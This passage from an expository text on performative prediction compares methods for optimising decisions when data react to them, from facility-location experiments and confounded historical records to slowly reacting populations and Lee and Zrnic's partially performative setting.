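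Shen and Liu compared their method with one of Hikima and Takeda's zeroth-order methods on the problem of choosing sites for facilities, where more customers come if a facility is nearby. The table shows each method's average profit after 1,000 and 5,000 samples of demand.

| Customer sites | Facilities | Local model, 1,000 samples | Zeroth-order, 1,000 samples | Local model, 5,000 samples | Zeroth-order, 5,000 samples |
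|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | 68.6 | 54.4 | 71.7 | 71.2 |
| 10 | 6 | 187.2 | 178.3 | 205.6 | 202.4 |
| 20 | 14 | 353.7 | 355.4 | 369.1 | 369.2 |

The local model gave an early lead on the smaller problems but not on the largest. Shen and Liu suggest that the model has too much to learn there. With 20 sites and 14 facilities, there are 280 demands and 28 coordinates, so R contains 7,840 slopes. The zeroth-order method estimates only the 28 components of the gradient. Both methods started from ten points, and the sample counts cover only the best of the ten runs. A planner building real facilities could not run so many trials, so the comparison is more relevant to simulated systems or to decisions that are easy to change.

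### Why old records may not be enough

Estimating the reaction from past records, without trials, can give the wrong answer if something else changed along with the firm's decisions. Suppose the shop puts an effort of 1 into its displays for most of the year and an effort of 2 in December, when mean interest is 0.5 higher anyway. Mean interest in its records is then 1.25 at an effort of 1 and 2 at an effort of 2. A line through these points has a slope of 0.75, three times the true ε. For any slope above 0.5, the predicted cost keeps falling as effort increases, so the shop would minimise it by building the largest display it can.

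The records are equally consistent with a strong effect of displays and with a weak effect plus a busy December. More years of the same practice would not show which is right, because effort and season always change together. If the manager chose the effort at random each week, it would no longer be linked to the season, and the estimated slope would tend to its true value.

Random trials also limit the damage from an incomplete model of people's reactions. Lin and Zrnic consider a developer who overlooks how people react to one of the deployed model's parameters. If the trials vary all the parameters independently, least squares still estimates the other reactions correctly. In old records, several parameters may have changed together, and the omission would then distort the other estimates too.

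Experiments can be hard to justify when lives are at stake. Fybish and Susnjak describe a hospital model that predicts which patients will be readmitted. A high-risk prediction leads to extra care, which may prevent the readmission. Suppose 20% of the patients flagged as high-risk are readmitted. The extra care may have halved a risk of 40%, or it may have done nothing for patients whose risk was always 20%. The hospital could find out by withholding the care at random, but few doctors would agree to that. It could instead compare readmission rates for patients just above and just below the cut-off for extra care, assuming they are alike apart from the care. This gives the effect for patients near the cut-off, but not for those at highest risk.

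Causal assumptions of this kind can replace some of the trials. In one of Lin and Zrnic's models, a fraction β of outcomes match the prediction and the rest follow the historical pattern, so the developer only has to estimate β. Their models of strategic applicants assume that people change their features but not their true outcomes. If what applicants did to raise their scores also made them more likely to repay, such a model would misjudge the effect of a stricter cut-off. The developer could not detect this mistake from data collected under a single lending rule.

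Even a random trial can mislead if people affect one another, because P_x is the distribution when everyone faces decision x, and in a trial only some people do. Suppose a traffic app sends half its drivers down a side road. The other half find the main road emptier than if nobody had been sent away, so the difference between the two groups' journey times is a poor estimate of how journey times would change if the app sent everyone down the side road.

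### Reactions that take time

A trial can also end before interest has fully reacted, and a method that seeks the optimal point may then stop close to where retraining would. Suppose again that mean interest moves only halfway each week towards the level that the present effort would eventually produce. A manager who changes the effort and measures interest a week later sees half the full reaction, and estimates ε as 0.125 instead of 0.25. A search that uses this estimate stops at an effort of 1.6 and earns 4% less than the best profit. If interest moves only a tenth of the way each week, the search stops at 1.38, close to the stable point of 1.33 that retraining reaches.

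Waiting longer would solve this but also slow down the search. The manager could instead measure interest in two successive weeks at the new level of effort. If the second week's change is half the first, and the pattern continues, the total change will be twice the first week's, which gives the correct ε. Izzo, Ying and Zou (2021), in *How to Learn when Data Gradually Reacts to Your Model*, extended performative gradient descent to populations like this, where the data depend on both the current model and the population's state before that model was deployed. They proved that the extended method converges, and it did substantially better than earlier methods in their experiments.

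### When the world changes too

Populations also change for reasons that have nothing to do with the decision. In *Partially Performative Prediction*, Lee and Zrnic (2026) combine both kinds of change in one distribution:

P_{t,x} = (1 − α_t)P_x + α_t Q_t.

Q_t is a distribution that the decision does not affect, and α_t is its share of the data in round t.

Retraining is more stable when some people do not react to the decision. In the shop whose customers dislike displays, each unit of effort lowered mean interest by 1.2, and the swings grew with each retraining. If 40% of customers order by telephone and never see the display, the average reaction is 0.6 × 1.2 = 0.72, and the swings die out. In general, retraining is stable for sensitivities up to γ/((1 − α)β), where α is the smallest share of people in any round who do not react.

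A larger external share also helps keep F convex. Under mixture dominance, the curvature of F is at least γ − 2(1 − α_t)εβ. In the display example with ε = 3/4, F is concave if all customers react, but convex with curvature 0.25 if half of them do not.

The disadvantage is that the best decision may keep moving. Lee and Zrnic therefore compare the cost in each round with the cost at that round's own stable or optimal point, and add up the differences. For retraining, the total excess over the stable points is at most a constant times one plus the distance that the stable point travels. For a zeroth-order method that tries two decisions in each round, the total excess over the optimal points after T rounds is at most of order

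d√T (1 + distance travelled by the optimal point),

provided that F is convex in every round. This guarantee is useful if the optimum moves only a few times or more and more slowly. If it moves by the same amount every round, the bound grows in proportion to T^(3/2), although the total loss cannot grow faster than T when costs are bounded.

They tested retraining in a simulation of credit applicants, whose features followed a normal distribution fitted to 1,500 real records. A larger external share increased the total excess over the stable points when the external distribution jumped at random every round, but reduced it when that distribution stayed fixed.

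Trying two decisions in the same round also helps when the world is changing. Suppose interest grows by 0.1 a week for outside reasons, and the manager raises effort by 0.1 a week. Comparing successive weeks, as performative gradient descent does, gives a slope of 1.25 instead of 0.25. If the manager instead randomly splits the customers into two groups and shows them different displays in the same week, the outside growth affects both groups equally and cancels out. Lee and Zrnic suggest splitting the population this way. For developers who get only one observation per deployment, they analyse a one-decision method, but its bound grows with T^(3/4) instead of √T.

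The table matches each learning method to the older one it most resembles.

| What the decision-maker knows about P_x | Older method | Learning method | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| P_x for every x | Stochastic programming | None needed | F may not be convex, or there may be too many distributions |
| Data from the current decision | Certainty equivalence | Retraining | It settles at a stable point or never settles |
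| The form of the density | Score function | Performative gradient descent (Izzo and colleagues) | Small steps give noisy slopes |
| That x shifts or stretches outcomes | Change of variables | Two-stage fitting (*Outside the Echo Chamber*) | The real reaction may have another form |
| A rough model of the reaction | Certainty equivalence after experiments | Plug-in optimisation (Lin and Zrnic) | More data cannot remove the model's bias |
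| That x shifts outcomes smoothly | Fitting a line near the current price | Local surrogate (Shen and Liu) | Large problems have too many slopes |
| Only the observed costs | REINFORCE and finite differences | Zeroth-order methods (Hikima and Takeda) | Estimates are noisy, and the search may stop at a local minimum |
| A limit on the sensitivity | Experiments with prices | Bandit methods | The data needed grow exponentially with the number of parameters |
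| That people react slowly | Markov decision process | Gradient descent with a population state | Measuring too early understates the reaction |
| That the world also changes | Continuing experiments | Two decisions per round (Lee and Zrnic) | The optimum may move faster than the search |
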